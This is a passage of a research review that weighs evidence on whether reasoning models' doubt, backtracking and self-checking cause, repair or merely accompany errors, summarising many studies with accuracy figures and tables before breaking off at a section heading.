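Let V be the chance that a model will reach the right answer from a given point in a trace. The eight continuations give an estimate of V. V rises when the model finds something useful and falls when the model goes wrong. But the expected value of V after the next stretch of text equals its current value, because the current value already accounts for all the ways that stretch could turn out.

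Suppose V is 50% before a stretch of reasoning. After the stretch, V is 80% in half of the attempts and 20% in the other half, so the stretch does no harm on average. Among the attempts that end wrong, four fifths come from the 20% group and one fifth from the 80% group. The average V for these attempts falls from 50% before the stretch to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32% after it.

| Attempts kept | V before the stretch | V after the stretch | Apparent effect of deleting it |
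|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | None |
| Only those that ended wrong | 50% | 32% | Gain of 18 points |
| Only those that ended right | 50% | 68% | Loss of 18 points |

The same holds in general. The average V among wrong attempts at a given cut is (E[V] − E[V²]) / P(wrong), where E is an average over all attempts. E[V] and P(wrong) don't depend on the cut, but E[V²] grows along the trace as attempts spread out towards certain success or certain failure, so the average V for wrong attempts falls.

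This argument does not require the stretch to be an abandoned branch. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) provides some evidence that the effect is large. It cut failed traces of a small Qwen3 model at ten evenly spaced points, regardless of what the text there contained. In the traces it plots, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, while those from later cuts rarely did.

Feng and colleagues' results therefore show that the attempts they edited went better without the deleted text, but not that failed branches do harm on average, or do more harm than other reasoning in attempts that happen to end badly.

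The loss of accuracy seems to be concentrated in the failed branches, which gives this view some support. DeepSeek R1's success rate was 20.9% just after the first failed branch and 23.8% just before the last one, so accuracy did not fall in between, as it would if every part of an unsuccessful attempt were similarly harmful. This comparison is rough, because in an attempt with only one failed branch the second point comes before the first. Claude could also see the whole trace when it marked the branches, and may have labelled some parts as failed because of what came after them.

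A better experiment would remove the bias by editing right and wrong attempts in the proportions the model produces them, and by marking a branch as abandoned using only the text up to that point. If researchers had only wrong attempts, they could also delete stretches of similar length and position that the model had not abandoned. Failed branches would be especially harmful only if deleting them helped more than deleting these stretches. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) has part of this design. It keeps one attempt per problem whatever the result, runs 64 continuations from each position it evaluates, and tests deletions in both wrong and right traces. But it deletes single tokens where the chance of success drops, rather than whole branches.

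Even a clean result from deleting failed branches would not show that backtracking itself is harmful, because the deletion removes both the wrong turn and the decision to leave it. A model already on a bad branch can either backtrack or carry on, and backtracking could be the better choice even if the rejected text does some harm afterwards. To test this, researchers would have to stop attempts partway down a branch and compare backtracking with carrying on. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) makes a different comparison, between discarding the whole attempt and continuing it using the same number of tokens.

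### What a summary keeps

For DeepSeek R1, summarising a branch instead of deleting it preserved about 85% of the gain from deletion for the first branch and 92% for the last. For GPT-oss-120B, it preserved about 81% for the last branch but only 17% for the first, where the improvement of 1.5 points could be due to chance.

The R1 results suggest that the harm comes from the detailed text of a branch, not from a record that the model tried something and gave up. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found a similar pattern in very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that call software tools. Leaving a failed call and its error message in the model's context before it tries again, which is the usual practice, made the same mistake more likely. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with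 a neutral acknowledgement, the results showed that the wording of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect.

Gumaan also tested complete deletion, which led to more repetition than any other option. Deleting the failure returned the model to the situation that had produced it, and because the model always chose the likeliest next token, it often made the same call again. Feng and colleagues sampled continuations with some randomness, so their models could continue differently after a deletion. How well deletion works may therefore depend partly on how the model samples.

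None of this explains GPT-oss's first branch. The model may have abandoned an approach that would have worked. A summary saying that the approach failed would make the model less likely to try it again, while deleting the branch would leave the approach open. This would matter most early in an attempt, before the model has settled on another method. Feng and colleagues' results don't test this idea, but researchers could test it by sorting the branches by whether the abandoned approach could have led to the answer.

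### Wrong text in the context

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence that rejected text causes errors. The researchers gave 11 models questions from eight reasoning tasks, with and without a wrong draft solution in the prompt, and told the models to verify any draft before answering. Both conditions used the same questions, and the researchers counted every answer, so selection on failed attempts can't explain the difference in accuracy.

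Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 points. On the science questions, GPT-oss-20B fell from 47.0% to 16.9%, and a 32-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 66.8% to 49.4%. The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5, tested only on mathematics, lost at most about six points with one draft, and Gemini 3 Pro at most four. Telling the models in the prompt that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. In a number puzzle, their new answers remained closer in structure to the wrong draft than answers written without it.

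Results varied more when a model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nemotron models then recovered much of their accuracy, and in some cases did better than with no draft, but GPT-oss-20B remained far below its normal level. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues suggest that failed branches within a trace may have a similar effect, but leave that to future work. Correct drafts generally improved accuracy, so the harm comes from wrong text. The drafts were also complete solutions with a final answer, mostly written by other models, so a model's own abandoned partial attempt may have less influence.

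Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed unhelpful reasoning at the start of a model's own trace and let the model continue. They tested five distilled versions of DeepSeek R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the inserted passages were wrong solutions to the question, and others solved a slightly different question. Both kinds sharply reduced accuracy. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but to at most about half its normal level.

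That result partly supports the causal view, since bad text continues to harm the model's reasoning even after the model has been prompted to doubt it. But it undermines the claim that expressing doubt causes errors, because doing so improved the results.

A more practical test is to remove text while the model is working, before the outcome of the attempt is known. *Free()* (2026) adds a trained module that periodically deletes redundant steps from a model's context. The module raised the score of DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale on a set of olympiad problems by 2.3%. It also raised Qwen3-235B's score from 0% to about 50% on tasks that needed more than 80,000 tokens of reasoning, but models tend to collapse into repeating themselves in traces that long. The module deletes redundant text of any kind, whether or not the model had rejected it. These results show that redundant text can be harmful, but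 not that the harmful text comes from doubt.

### Failed retries

Some researchers make the same argument about whole attempts. When an AI agent fails at a task and tries again, the record of the failure usually stays in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this as a chain of T steps. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability ε₁ after a failed attempt. The chances of completing the chain are then p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ, and the chance of success within K attempts is

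P = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)].

Yang applied this formula to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on the first try and 81.2% within three. If the tries were independent, the agent should have solved 98.6% within three. Assuming eight steps per task, the formula fits the data when a failed attempt makes each later step 7.1 times as likely to fail.

The close fit means little, because Yang chose two parameters, p₀ and p₁, to match two numbers. The agent also retries only the tasks it has failed, which are harder than average, so later attempts would succeed less often even in a clean context. Yang's comparison cases show this. An agent called USEagent started afresh each time and solved 33.2% of tasks at the first try, which implies 86.7% within five if tries are independent. It solved only 49.5%, a larger shortfall than the one attributed to contamination.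 Yang attributes USEagent's shortfall to task difficulty but doesn't correct the 7.1 for it. As in Feng and colleagues' editing experiment, looking only at what happens after failure makes the earlier text seem more harmful than it may be.

### Reflection set off by a first guess

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that unnecessary reflection starts when a model's careful reasoning contradicts the rough guess it formed as soon as it had the question. They say this conflict prompts the model to keep checking even when its reasoning is right. For example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly counts three r's in "strawberry" but keeps rechecking the result because its first guess is two.

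They measured the guess by making models skip their reasoning and answer at once, 64 times per question. They then split the questions into halves by how far these guesses were from the answer the model reached after reasoning. Across three models and three of their datasets, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap. The extra length came after the first answer, which the models took about equally long to reach whatever the size of the gap. This makes it less likely that harder questions explain both the worse guesses and the longer traces.

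Two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model support a causal link. In the first, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer in its trace, so that the question could not trigger the guess again. This shortened the reasoning after that point by 31% to 54%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on simple letter-counting tasks and rose on harder ones, from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 and from 36.7% to 46.7% on AIME 2025. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gains are one and three extra correct answers. Many of the improvements came on problems where the model had previously got stuck repeating itself and never finished.

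In the second intervention, they implanted guesses by training the model on statements that answered particular letter-counting questions. They trained the comparison models in the same way on unrelated statements.

| Implanted guess | Length, unrelated training | Length, implanted guess | Accuracy, unrelated training | Accuracy, implanted guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 355.5 | 454.9 | 89.5% | 83.4% |
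| Correct | 600.8 | 412.1 | 67.0% | 76.6% |

Wrong guesses made the model reason for longer, and correct ones made it stop sooner. The change in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a model trained on a false statement may repeat it with or without extra reflection. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a wrong first guess wastes tokens and occasionally sends the model into a loop where it fails to reach the answer. The result also fits part of the view that these behaviours only reveal errors, since the reflection here has a cause that was present before the model wrote anything.

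### Abandoned branches and unsupported steps

The most direct evidence against the causal view comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*. They studied Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, a number game and planning problems. In these tasks, a program can check whether a solution is still reachable from any point, so they could identify branches the model abandoned that could have succeeded. For each kind of failure, they compared attempts of the same length on the same task and estimated an odds ratio for a wrong answer, where 1 means no association.

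Abandoning a promising branch had a ratio of 1.07. It mainly added effort, since the model typically spent about a fifth of the trace elsewhere before returning. Deriving something from a hypothesis the model had already rejected, which is very close to the mechanism the causal view proposes, had a ratio of 0.66. Drawing a conclusion that the established results did not permit had a ratio of 2.90, and committing to an answer that contradicted those results had a ratio of 10.12.

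These are observational figures from one small model, and some kinds of failure are tied to the outcome by definition. For example, attempts that left a finished correct solution to search elsewhere had a ratio of only 0.08, but a model can do that only if it has already found the answer. Comparing attempts of equal length may also hide some of the harm, if abandoning branches lengthens attempts and longer attempts fail more. Still, if rejected text regularly led this model into wrong answers, attempts that built on rejected hypotheses should have ended wrong more often than others of the same length, but they ended wrong less often.

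## The view that the behaviours repair errors

On the repair view, hedging, backtracking and self-checking help models correct their errors. These behaviours are associated with failure because models use them mostly when something has gone wrong. If this is right, they should appear more often after errors than after correct steps, and attempts that have gone wrong should succeed more often with them than without them.

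### Doubt after errors

In *Oops, Wait* (2026), Hwang, Heo and colleagues measured how likely models were to begin a new paragraph with particular words. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability of "wait" was 25.8% in wrong attempts and 15.4% in right ones. Hwang and colleagues interpret the extra "waits" as efforts to correct faulty reasoning, but the figures would look the same if the word harmed the reasoning or had no effect.

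In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model writes "wait" more often after an error. They gave it the opening steps of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. The model, a version of the open 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, had been trained by reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on reasoning traces. It wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the faulty openings and 25.4% of the correct ones, up from 47.1% and 19.9% before the reinforcement learning.

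The two versions differed only in the inserted error, so item difficulty can't explain the gap. Mistakes make this model write "wait". That fits the symptom view just as well, so choosing between the two views depends on what the model does after it writes "wait".

### Silent divergence

Kim and colleagues offer the most developed theory of how doubt could help. They distinguish procedural steps, which carry out the solution, from "epistemic verbalization", which expresses uncertainty about how the solution is going. A model that writes only procedural steps can drift away from the right answer while each step still seems to follow from the last, so nothing prompts it to go back. They call this drift "silent divergence".

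They call a correction reactive if it follows a visible sign of error and proactive if it starts from doubt alone. The table shows how many attempts at competition problems contained each kind, according to their judge, GPT-5.

| Model | Reactive | Proactive | Proactive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models without reasoning training, combined | 108 | 16 | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 576 | 179 | 23.7% |
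| Qwen3-14B | 484 | 138 | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 475 | 256 | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 471 | 209 | 30.7% |

None of the six standard models corrected itself in more than 44 of its 4,800 attempts. Lower accuracy can't explain so large a gap, although it does leave weaker models with fewer right answers that could contain a correction. Qwen2.5-32B got three quarters of its attempts right, and only ten of those contained a correction.

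The counts show that reasoning models often make mistakes, notice them and recover. But GPT-5 searched only correct attempts, so the counts leave out every attempt in which doubt did not help or led the model away from a correct solution.

The evidence for silent divergence is weaker. GPT-5 labelled 58.4% of the wrong answers from five standard models as "reasoning collapse", but that label covers repetition, incoherence, endless loops, invented theorems and drifting to a different problem, and many of these are not silent. In one example, Qwen3-8B-Base has to find the smallest sphere that can hold any box with a given surface area and volume. It writes down an identity, writes that it needs another approach, and then writes down the same identity again. It is still repeating this at step 245, having stated its difficulty many times without making progress.

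A version of the same model fine-tuned on traces full of doubt reaches the right answer. It starts by looking for the box with the shortest diagonal, then writes "Wait, wait a second!" and notes that the sphere must fit the box with the longest diagonal. The "wait" is useful because the model then identifies a specific mistake, which the base model never finds.

### Whether unwritten doubt can affect later text

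Kim and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model's uncertainty is "informationally inert" until the model writes it down. They argue that a language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, so an unwritten doubt can't influence what follows.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, computes intermediate results at every layer as it processes each token, and later tokens draw on those results through a mechanism called attention. A doubt that forms at one token can therefore affect later ones even if the model never puts it into words.

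The text determines these internal results, since anyone with the model could recompute them from the same words. Kim and colleagues write Z for the model's internal assessment, Y for the correct answer and s for the text so far. Their formal argument allows I(Y; Z | s) to be greater than zero, meaning that Z holds information about Y that s does not. This is a problem because the quantity is zero if s determines Z. A written doubt can't add information in this sense either, because the model produces it from s and chance. It can only change what the model does with the information it already has.

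*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides experimental evidence that a model's internal states matter independently of the text. Tsui placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. Fourteen models without reasoning training recovered from their "own" mistakes 64.5% less often on average than from the user's. In two of these models, Tsui then shifted the internal activity at the last token of the mistake towards the pattern that occurs when the mistake is the user's. In most tests the models corrected the mistake more often, even though the text stayed the same. This shows that changing the internal activity at a single token can affect what a model writes afterwards, though an artificial edit is not the same as a natural doubt.

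A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Writing down a doubt makes it easy to use in every later step, and writing "let me check" makes a check likely to come next.

### A proof that doubt leads to convergence

Kim and colleagues also prove that occasional doubt is enough to make a model converge on an answer. Let H be the entropy of the model's distribution over possible answers. The proof assumes that whenever H is above a threshold η, every expression of doubt lowers it by at least δ. If the model expresses doubt with probability at least ρ at each such step, the expected number of steps τ until H reaches η satisfies

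E[τ] ≤ (E[H₀] − η) / (ρδ),

where H₀ is the entropy at the start. If suitable values of ρ and δ exist for every η, the expected entropy tends to zero. The chance of a visible error doesn't appear in the formula, so doubt works even when the divergence is silent.

The proof adds up the reductions in entropy (H), which average at least ρδ per step and can't total more than the initial entropy. It has a small slip. The last reduction can take H well below η, so the safe bound is E[H₀] / (ρδ). For a model that starts with four equally likely answers (H₀ = 1.39), expresses doubt once per 100 tokens and lowers H by 0.05 each time, the average is at most 2,780 tokens.

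The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that each expression of doubt is informative. The same proof would work for "therefore", or for any other word assumed to lower the entropy every time. The proof also assumes that the entropy never rises, which rules out a "wait" that makes a model less certain of a correct answer. The two sides disagree about whether such harmful doubts are common.

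Low entropy also means only that the model strongly favours one answer, which may be wrong. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut traces from five models at regular intervals and made the models answer immediately. As the traces grew longer, confidence rose at similar rates for right and wrong answers.

Another theoretical paper, *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), has a similar limitation. It derives conditions under which reflection makes a search through possible steps efficient, but assumes that reflection can locate an error to within a bounded distance.

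### Adding doubt to failed attempts

The main experimental support for the assumption comes from adding doubt to failed attempts. Kim and colleagues collected wrong attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on three sets of competition problems. They cut each attempt at 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% of its length and had the model continue four times from each cut. They added either nothing or one of four short phrases, depending on the condition. Two phrases began with "hmm" and expressed doubt about the work so far, and one of these also included a statement that the model would reconsider. The other two began with "wait". One was a question about whether the work was correct, and the other was a statement that the model would check it again.

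Adding a phrase of doubt corrected around 15% of the failed attempts. Recovery became rarer at later cuts in every condition, but the rate fell fastest without a phrase, to close to zero at the 90% cut. The wording made little difference, though "wait" worked slightly better than "hmm".

The comparison avoids the bias in Feng and colleagues' deletion experiment, because the continuations with and without a phrase start from the same place. The phrases did help these attempts. But the experiment starts only from failed attempts, so it can't measure how often the same phrases would spoil an attempt that was going well. At the late cuts, the models almost never recovered without a phrase, so a phrase that only diverted them could hardly have made their results worse. The experiment also had no neutral interruption, so it isn't clear whether the phrases helped by expressing doubt or just by interrupting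 the reasoning.

Tsui found an even larger effect. Adding "Wait" after an inserted mistake closed 89.3% of the gap between how often models corrected the user's mistakes and how often they corrected their own. This experiment also started only from mistakes, and inserted mistakes may be unusually easy to fix. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

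Experiments that aren't limited to failures measure the net effect, and their results are mixed. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of traces on olympiad problems, and accuracy rose for both models tested. The models had written those traces with a long input in the prompt, which seems to make them check less, so there may have been more errors to repair than usual. On a subset of competition problems, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that an instruction to reconsider raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 6.0 points and lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4.2. Conversely, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they blocked their nine doubt words or fine-tuned models on traces without doubt.

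### When checking pays

The net effect of doubt depends partly on how often the doubted reasoning is wrong. Kim and colleagues took 80 attempts from each of four reasoning models, all containing a doubt with no visible error behind it. They gave GPT-5 the correct answer and asked whether the reasoning just before the doubt was on a wrong path. GPT-5 judged that it was in 24.4% of cases on average, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

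Doubts can be related to errors even when most of them follow sound reasoning. Suppose reasoning is on a wrong path at one point in ten, and a model writes "wait" at the rates Kou and colleagues measured. The model would then write "wait" after an error at 7.4% of points (0.1 × 73.7%) and after sound reasoning at 22.9% (0.9 × 25.4%). Only about 24% of the "waits" would follow errors, even though the word is almost three times as likely after an error.

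Kim and colleagues argue that a noisy signal is better than none, because nothing else would expose a silent error. That holds only if false alarms do little damage. Let p be the chance that the path is wrong when the model checks, r the chance that the check repairs a wrong path, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. Both r and h have to be measured against what would have happened without the check, since the model might have found the error later anyway. Checking gains p·r and loses (1 − p)·h, so it pays when

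p·r > (1 − p)·h, or equivalently h < r × p / (1 − p).

When 24.4% of the checked paths are wrong (p = 0.244), checks do more good than harm only if the share of right paths they spoil (h) is less than about 0.32 times the share of wrong paths they repair (r). If they repair half of the wrong paths, they can spoil up to about 16% of the right ones. If they repair 15%, the limit is about 5%. For Qwen3-14B, whose doubts are the least accurate of the four models, h must stay below 0.19r.

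*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does the same accounting for models that revise a finished answer. It splits accuracy after revision into the right answers a model keeps and the wrong ones it fixes, and finds that prompts that raise one tend to lower the other. A prompt urging Llama3-8B to look for errors raised the share of wrong answers it fixed from 29.3% to 48.7%, but lowered the share of right answers it kept from 90.9% to 67.8%.

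*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) formally states the break-even condition for checking and shows how quickly it tightens as accuracy rises. When 75% of a model's answers are already right, it must repair wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones to break even. At 95%, the repair rate must be nineteen times the spoiling rate.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both rates for 29 open models that answered a question and then reviewed their answer. The table gives four results, along with the highest spoiling rate each model could have had without losing accuracy.

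| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even spoiling rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | Above 100% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 12.4% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal inference | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 20.1% | +11.2 |
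| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 4.2% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but still gained 25.5 points because it started with so few right answers. Its first score is suspiciously low, though, since Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the older Llama3-8B on the same benchmark. Some of the gain may therefore come from the way the test was run.

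If these rates applied to doubts within a trace, with p at 24.4%, the ranking would change. Checking would repair more answers than it spoiled for the two DeepSeek models and Llama-3.1-70B, but not for Llama-3.1-8B, whose spoiling rate is 0.55 times its repair rate. The rates may not apply, though, because they come from rechecking finished answers, while a doubt in mid-trace often concerns a single step.

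Repeated checking also moves accuracy towards a limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that the rate at which checking corrects wrong answers (r) and the rate at which it spoils right ones (h) stay constant from round to round. Accuracy then settles at r / (r + h), which would be 92% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. A model that starts above its limit loses accuracy by checking, as Llama-3.1-70B did.

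Kim and colleagues report p within traces, but not r or h. Ballon and colleagues measured how often models lose right answers over a whole trace by comparing the answers they gave with no reasoning to those they gave after a full trace. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, 7% to 11% of answers went from right to wrong, compared with 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro, a broader benchmark. More went from wrong to right.

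In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) had models that reason about images give an answer after every line of their traces. The models reached a right answer but ended on a wrong one in about 4% to more than 20% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures probably overstate the damage, since a model that is guessing has many chances to be briefly right. Both studies also count every right answer that was lost, whether or not doubt caused the loss, so neither gives a value for h.

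There is better evidence that further reasoning can recover from a wrong start. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that led one model to a wrong answer on GPQA-Diamond and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. Given the first fifth of the trace, the second model was right in 20.8% to 34.1% of cases when it had to answer at once, and in 42.9% to 68.1% when it could continue reasoning. Given four fifths, it was right in 16.4% to 24.6% of cases when it had to answer at once, and in 25.5% to 50.3% when it could continue. Recovery was harder after a longer wrong start, but still common. Some of these models may have solved the problem afresh without identifying the error.

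### Teaching the behaviours before training

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) argued earlier for the repair view in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Both started out poor at it, but after training Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen had checked its work and backtracked from the start, while Llama rarely did either.

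To test whether this mattered, they first fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained these behaviours. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched Qwen or did better. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones if they showed the behaviours. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%, so extra length wasn't enough. When the examples also included setting subgoals and working backwards from the target, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

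This is good evidence that the behaviours can help a model learn, which is hard to explain if they mainly cause errors. But Countdown consists mostly of trying combinations and rejecting them, so the behaviours may help less on other tasks. Gandhi and colleagues partly addressed this by training Llama on mathematical web pages rewritten to show the behaviours. This again brought Llama level with Qwen, while training on similar pages without the behaviours did not, but they still measured the result on Countdown.

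Later work found that large gains in accuracy don't require words such as "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement learning runs on models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs the word remained almost absent. Other openings such as "hmm" and "let me check" didn't replace it. Kou and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on 512 traces full of "Wait" and then trained it by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word disappeared.

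These results count against the idea that a model must write "wait" to reason well, but a model can also check its work without writing that it is doing so. Gandhi and colleagues observed this in Qwen. Early in training it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", and later it tried one combination after another, without such remarks, until it reached the target.

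## The view that most of the behaviours change nothing

On the no-effect view, most visible self-checking neither causes errors nor fixes them, as when a model recalculates $18 and gets $18 again. Phrases such as "let me double-check" are, on this view, habits from training. The model tends to write them once it has settled on an answer, and it would have given the same answer without them.

### Checks after the first answer

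The main evidence comes from *First Try Matters*, which covers eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 traces per model. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace and listed every line that gave an answer or was one trivial step from it (a fraction m/n, for example, when the question asks for m + n). A separate program checked whether the answers were right. Human reviewers accepted about 94% of a sample of 426 extracted answers.

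A reflection here is all the text between one candidate answer and the next. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens, yet final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers. The table gives averages over the eight models. Its last column shows the net fall in wrong answers as a share of wrong first answers.

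| Problems | Candidate answers per trace | Tokens after first answer | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 2,782 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.4 | 2,703 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 4.6 | 2,649 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.8 | 2,883 | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 5.6 | 2,063 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

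Models proposed the most answers on MATH-500, the easiest set, which suggests that they don't direct their checking to where it is needed. But two of the eight models proposed fewer answers there than on AIME 2024, and all eight wrote fewer tokens after the first answer. Rechecking an easy problem takes few tokens, so a model can do it more often and still write less.

Chen and colleagues found much the same in two models from early 2025. Checking after an answer led DeepSeek-R1 to correct only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning.

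Many of the errors could be corrected, though. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself, cut the trace after the first wrong answer, and gave the model instructions and examples for finding the cause of an error and changing strategy. It then got 43 of the 62 right. Because the test included only failures, it doesn't show how many right answers the same instructions would turn wrong. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself better without such help.

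Outside mathematics, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions that met fixed rules, then to replace the ones that failed. When a replacement also failed, it had the same kind of fault as the original in 88.8% of cases if the models simply tried again, and in 84% to 85% if they first wrote an explanation, instructions or keywords about what had gone wrong. Reflection therefore did little to stop the models from repeating a fault, though it took place between attempts rather than within a trace.

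### What a confirming check can still do

A perfect checker would also confirm most answers, because most first answers are right (about 77% in *First Try Matters*). Repeated checks raise the confirmation rate further. If a model gets its first answer wrong and its next five right, the trace contains one correction and four confirmations, even though checking fixed the answer.

The share of wrong answers removed is therefore more informative. It is close to zero on AIME, as the no-effect view predicts, but 42% on MATH-500. The newest DeepSeek model in the study improved from 95.2% to 98.4% on MATH-500, reducing its wrong answers from 24 to 8 out of 500. Habitual checking can still catch rare errors, even though a check that confirms a right answer changes nothing in that attempt.

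Some of these corrections may not be real. If the extracting model mistakes an intermediate value for the first answer, the actual answer will look like a correction. Only 9% of first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so a few such mistakes would noticeably inflate the number of corrections.

A more direct test is to stop the model at its first answer. The researchers tried this on Qwen3-8B, using a small model they had trained to detect candidate answers. Stopping early reduced token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so errors more than doubled, from 13 to 28. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's final answers had been only 0.4 points more accurate than its first ones, but stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The detector therefore probably stopped some attempts before they had reached an answer, and it may have done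 so on MATH-500 too.

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that continuing after a first solution does more harm than good. The analysis excluded attempts in which the first and later solutions were all correct. In the rest of Qwen3-8B's attempts at AIME 2025, later solutions turned a correct answer wrong in 15.5% of cases and a wrong one correct in 5.4%. If the model's final accuracy was about 71%, as in *First Try Matters*, these rates imply a net loss of about 3 percentage points over all attempts. *First Try Matters* found a net gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same competition.

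The two studies divide traces differently. Jiang and colleagues treat a whole worked approach as the first solution, which may include several candidate answers and some corrections, whereas *First Try Matters* starts counting at the first line with an answer. This could explain why Jiang and colleagues found fewer corrections, but not why they found so many spoiled answers.

Their other results fit the no-effect view better. They inserted prompts pointing out early errors into Qwen3-8B's traces. During the first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, 64.2% of its responses were "fake corrections", which changed the wording but kept the faulty reasoning, and in another 31.1% it refused to correct anything.

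All these results concern what happens after the first answer, which comes late on hard problems. On AIME 2024, the eight models wrote an average of 9,701 tokens before their first answer, 78% of the total. Any effect of hedging, backtracking or checking in those tokens is already included in the first answer's accuracy, so *First Try Matters* can't show that these behaviours had no effect there.

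### Training on more reflection

Training on traces full of checks makes models better, which is odd if checks after an answer do so little. *First Try Matters* investigated this with traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. The researchers cut each trace at each of its first six candidate answers and had the original model write the final answer from there. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because longer traces use more tokens, the set cut at the first answer covered 6,754 questions and the set cut at the sixth only 3,405.

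They took a Llama model and a Qwen model that had no reasoning training and fine-tuned them on these sets. With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on the longest traces led to accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and later corrections for 0.3, although the models wrote an extra 5,636 tokens after the first answer. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from better first answers.

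The researchers suggest that reflections help a model solve new problems by showing it several ways to solve the same one. If so, a check that changes nothing in its own trace can still be useful for training. The traces mostly repeated a right answer, so the models had little chance to learn how to correct a wrong one.

A second experiment did give the models a chance to learn self-correction. It used about 6,000 problems, each with one trace in which the model corrected a wrong answer and one in which it only confirmed a right one. The share of correcting traces in the training data ranged from none to all. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next candidate was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9% and did not rise with the share of correcting traces. Accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points. Examples of successful correction therefore did not teach these models to correct themselves.

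### Changes of approach

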